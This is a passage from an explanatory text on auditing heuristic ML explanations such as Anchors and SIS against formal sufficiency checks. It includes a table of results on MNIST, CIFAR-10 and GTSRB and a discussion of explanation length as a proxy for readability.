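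Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva did an audit of this kind for boosted trees in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). On most of their datasets, the vast majority of the heuristic explanations proved inadequate when checked against every possible instance. That year, Narodytska and colleagues also used model counting to measure how far explanations from Anchors fall short. They wrote the model and the explanation as a formula and estimated how many instances support the explanation. For the set {h, i} in the loan example, the result would be three out of four.

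Both audits count every combination of features, however unlikely, which is a strict standard for a method that samples plausible inputs. Bassan and colleagues used a milder standard in 2025, allowing pixels outside the explanation to change only slightly. They tested Anchors and SIS ("sufficient input subsets"), another method based on sampling, on 100 images per dataset.

| dataset | Anchors: sufficient | SIS: sufficient | Anchors: seconds | SIS: seconds | Bassan and colleagues: seconds |
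|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 22% | 0.56 | 323 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0% | 1.2 | 554 | 1,181 |
| GTSRB | 17% | 6% | 0.14 | 95 | 10,235 |

Most of the sets from Anchors and SIS failed even this test, so the failures do not come only from images of random noise. Verifiers that rely on bounds cannot always prove that a sufficient set is sufficient, so the true percentages of sufficient sets may be somewhat higher. Anchors aims only for sets that preserve the label with high probability, so a set that fails here may still predict the label of nearly every slightly altered image.

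For neural networks, a user has to choose between an answer in about a second and a guarantee that can take minutes or hours, but for models with small circuits, guaranteed answers are also fast. Huang and colleagues also ran Anchors on their 19 decision trees, and it took 0.4 to 58 seconds per explanation. Listing *all* the culprits and necessary reasons of a decision on the same trees took less than 0.4 seconds on average. The gap was widest on a dataset with 334 features, where Anchors took 58 seconds and the exact method took about a thousandth of a second.

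### Length and readability

These experiments use length as a stand-in for how easy an explanation is to understand. Bassan and colleagues call it a common assumption that smaller explanations are more meaningful, and *FAME* treats length as the only measure of quality once sufficiency is guaranteed. The experiments measure lengths and running times but don't test that assumption on readers. A set of 200 pixels that traces the outline of a seven may be easier to grasp than 20 scattered ones. The nearest evidence about people is Ruth Byrne's psychological work, mentioned earlier, which concerns explanations in general. It favours necessary reasons, which were also faster to list than culprits in Ji and Darwiche's experiment.
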